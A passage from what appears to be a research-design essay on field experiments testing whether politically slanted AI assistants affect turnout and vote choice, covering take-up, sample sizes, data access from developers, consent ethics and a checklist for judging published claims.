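Two experiments already cover parts of this design. In the weeks around the November 2024 election, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned California voters to a chatbot or an ordinary digital voter guide and surveyed them three times (*BallotBot*). The chatbot improved voters' answers to in-depth questions about ballot measures. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a similar experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Both tested chatbots built to inform voters about ballots, so they provide little evidence about an assistant that people mostly use for other things.

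The offer must change behavior, and often it doesn't. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that in the Chinese experiment with uncensored internet, access alone didn't make people seek out uncensored news, but access plus encouragement to use it changed their beliefs. In a healthcare trial reported in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), only 17.1 percent of patients offered a chatbot used it, and the effects among those patients were about five times the effects of the offer.

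Low take-up greatly increases the sample size needed. If 60 percent of people vote, detecting a 1-point change in turnout takes about 75,000 participants, assuming that everyone offered the assistant uses it and nobody else does. If only 17.1 percent of those offered it use it, the number rises to 2.6 million. It is better to recruit people who already use an assistant and randomize which version they get, although this measures the effect of a slant and not the effect of having an assistant at all.

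Participants can still open a different assistant on their phones. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longer-running chatbot experiment, asked people how often they used AI elsewhere, and its main results held after controlling for their answers. Browsing records measure use better than memory does, and *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) used them in a field experiment that assigned young Americans to follow online creators during the 2024 campaign. Largely apolitical creators raised political knowledge about half as much as political ones did, with only a quarter of the political content. This is encouraging for studies of assistants, where politics also comes up only occasionally. People assigned to nonpolitical creators also spent more time on YouTube, which may have taught them something about politics. A trial of a slanted assistant therefore needs a comparison group with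 an unslanted one, to separate the effect of the slant from the effect of using an assistant.

### Turnout records, surveys and area totals

In the United States, official records show whether a person voted but not for whom. In many states they also show party registration and which party's primary a person voted in, so a trial during primary season could provide a little evidence about vote choice as well as turnout.

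For the general election, researchers have to ask people how they voted. Some participants will drop out or misreport, but researchers can at least identify those who falsely claim to have voted by matching responses to turnout records. Surveys also need fewer people because earlier answers predict later ones well. About 16,000 participants are enough to detect a 1-point shift if earlier answers explain 80 percent of the variation in how people vote and everyone uses the version of the assistant they were assigned.

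Area vote totals record actual votes for parties and include effects on people who never use the assistant, but they are poorly suited to a trial with volunteers. If 5 percent of an area's voters take part and the assistant moves them 1 point, the area's total moves by 0.05 points (the 71-times row of the table). Area totals become useful only if a developer changes something for everybody in randomly chosen areas, for example by releasing a new feature a few months early in half of the country's counties.

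### What companies would have to share

The developer's own tests are probably the most valuable data. If the developer assigned versions at random, records of who received which version would give researchers an experiment. Corpus and colleagues had no such records for the 26 weeks when Change.org tested its writing tool on some users before the full launch, so they had to leave those weeks out.

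Researchers would also need:

- weekly counts of users by small area, with a minimum group size to protect privacy
- the share of conversations about politics, counted by a published method
- the date and content of every change to the model or its instructions
- continued access to old versions, so that others can check the slant

Accurate access data matter because errors in them distorted the original Fox estimates. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* lists regional differences in adoption among the basic questions that data on AI should answer, but national reports are too coarse to match to votes. European researchers may be able to get more detailed data. Shi and colleagues note that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from such services to study risks to elections.

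### Altering political information near an election

A study that measures real votes may change some of them. If 8,000 people use an assistant that shifts their votes 1 percentage point toward one party, the expected change is 80 votes. Researchers can keep the net change close to zero by slanting equal numbers of assistants each way, and can avoid places where 80 votes might decide an election. Neither step removes the effect on individual participants, so the study needs their consent.

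Asking for consent by telling people exactly how their assistant leans would weaken the effect, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment suggests. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that their assistant may be politically slanted, without saying in which direction, and to let them leave at any time. It is harder to decide when to debrief them. Debriefing before election day, as Lin and colleagues did, protects the election but rules out measuring votes, while waiting until afterward lets researchers measure votes but leaves the election unprotected.

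The safest version gives one group the ordinary assistant and the other an assistant with better-balanced answers, so nobody gets worse information than they would have otherwise. No group should get altered facts about how, when or where to vote. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI were inconsistent in directing voters to official sources, so a trial could add a link to those sources for everyone.

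### A checklist for published claims

1. Is the outcome an opinion, a stated vote or a counted one? Hackenburg and colleagues point out that research on AI persuasion has almost entirely measured attitudes.
2. Did anyone tell the AI to persuade?
3. Was the comparison an opposing chatbot, a search engine or no information at all?
4. Does the figure cover everyone who was offered the AI, or only those who used it?
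5. Why did some people use it and others not? If they chose to, look for a placebo test on an election before the AI existed.
6. How many separate decisions created the difference in access? Count those, not the voters.
7. Could the study have detected a realistic effect? Multiply the standard error by 2.8. If the answer is 3 points, "no effect" tells you very little about an effect of 1 point.
8. How long after the conversation did the researchers measure the effect, and did they do so before or after people voted?
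9. Which version of the assistant did people use, and did it lean the same way for everyone?
10. Did the researchers name their main outcome before they saw the data?
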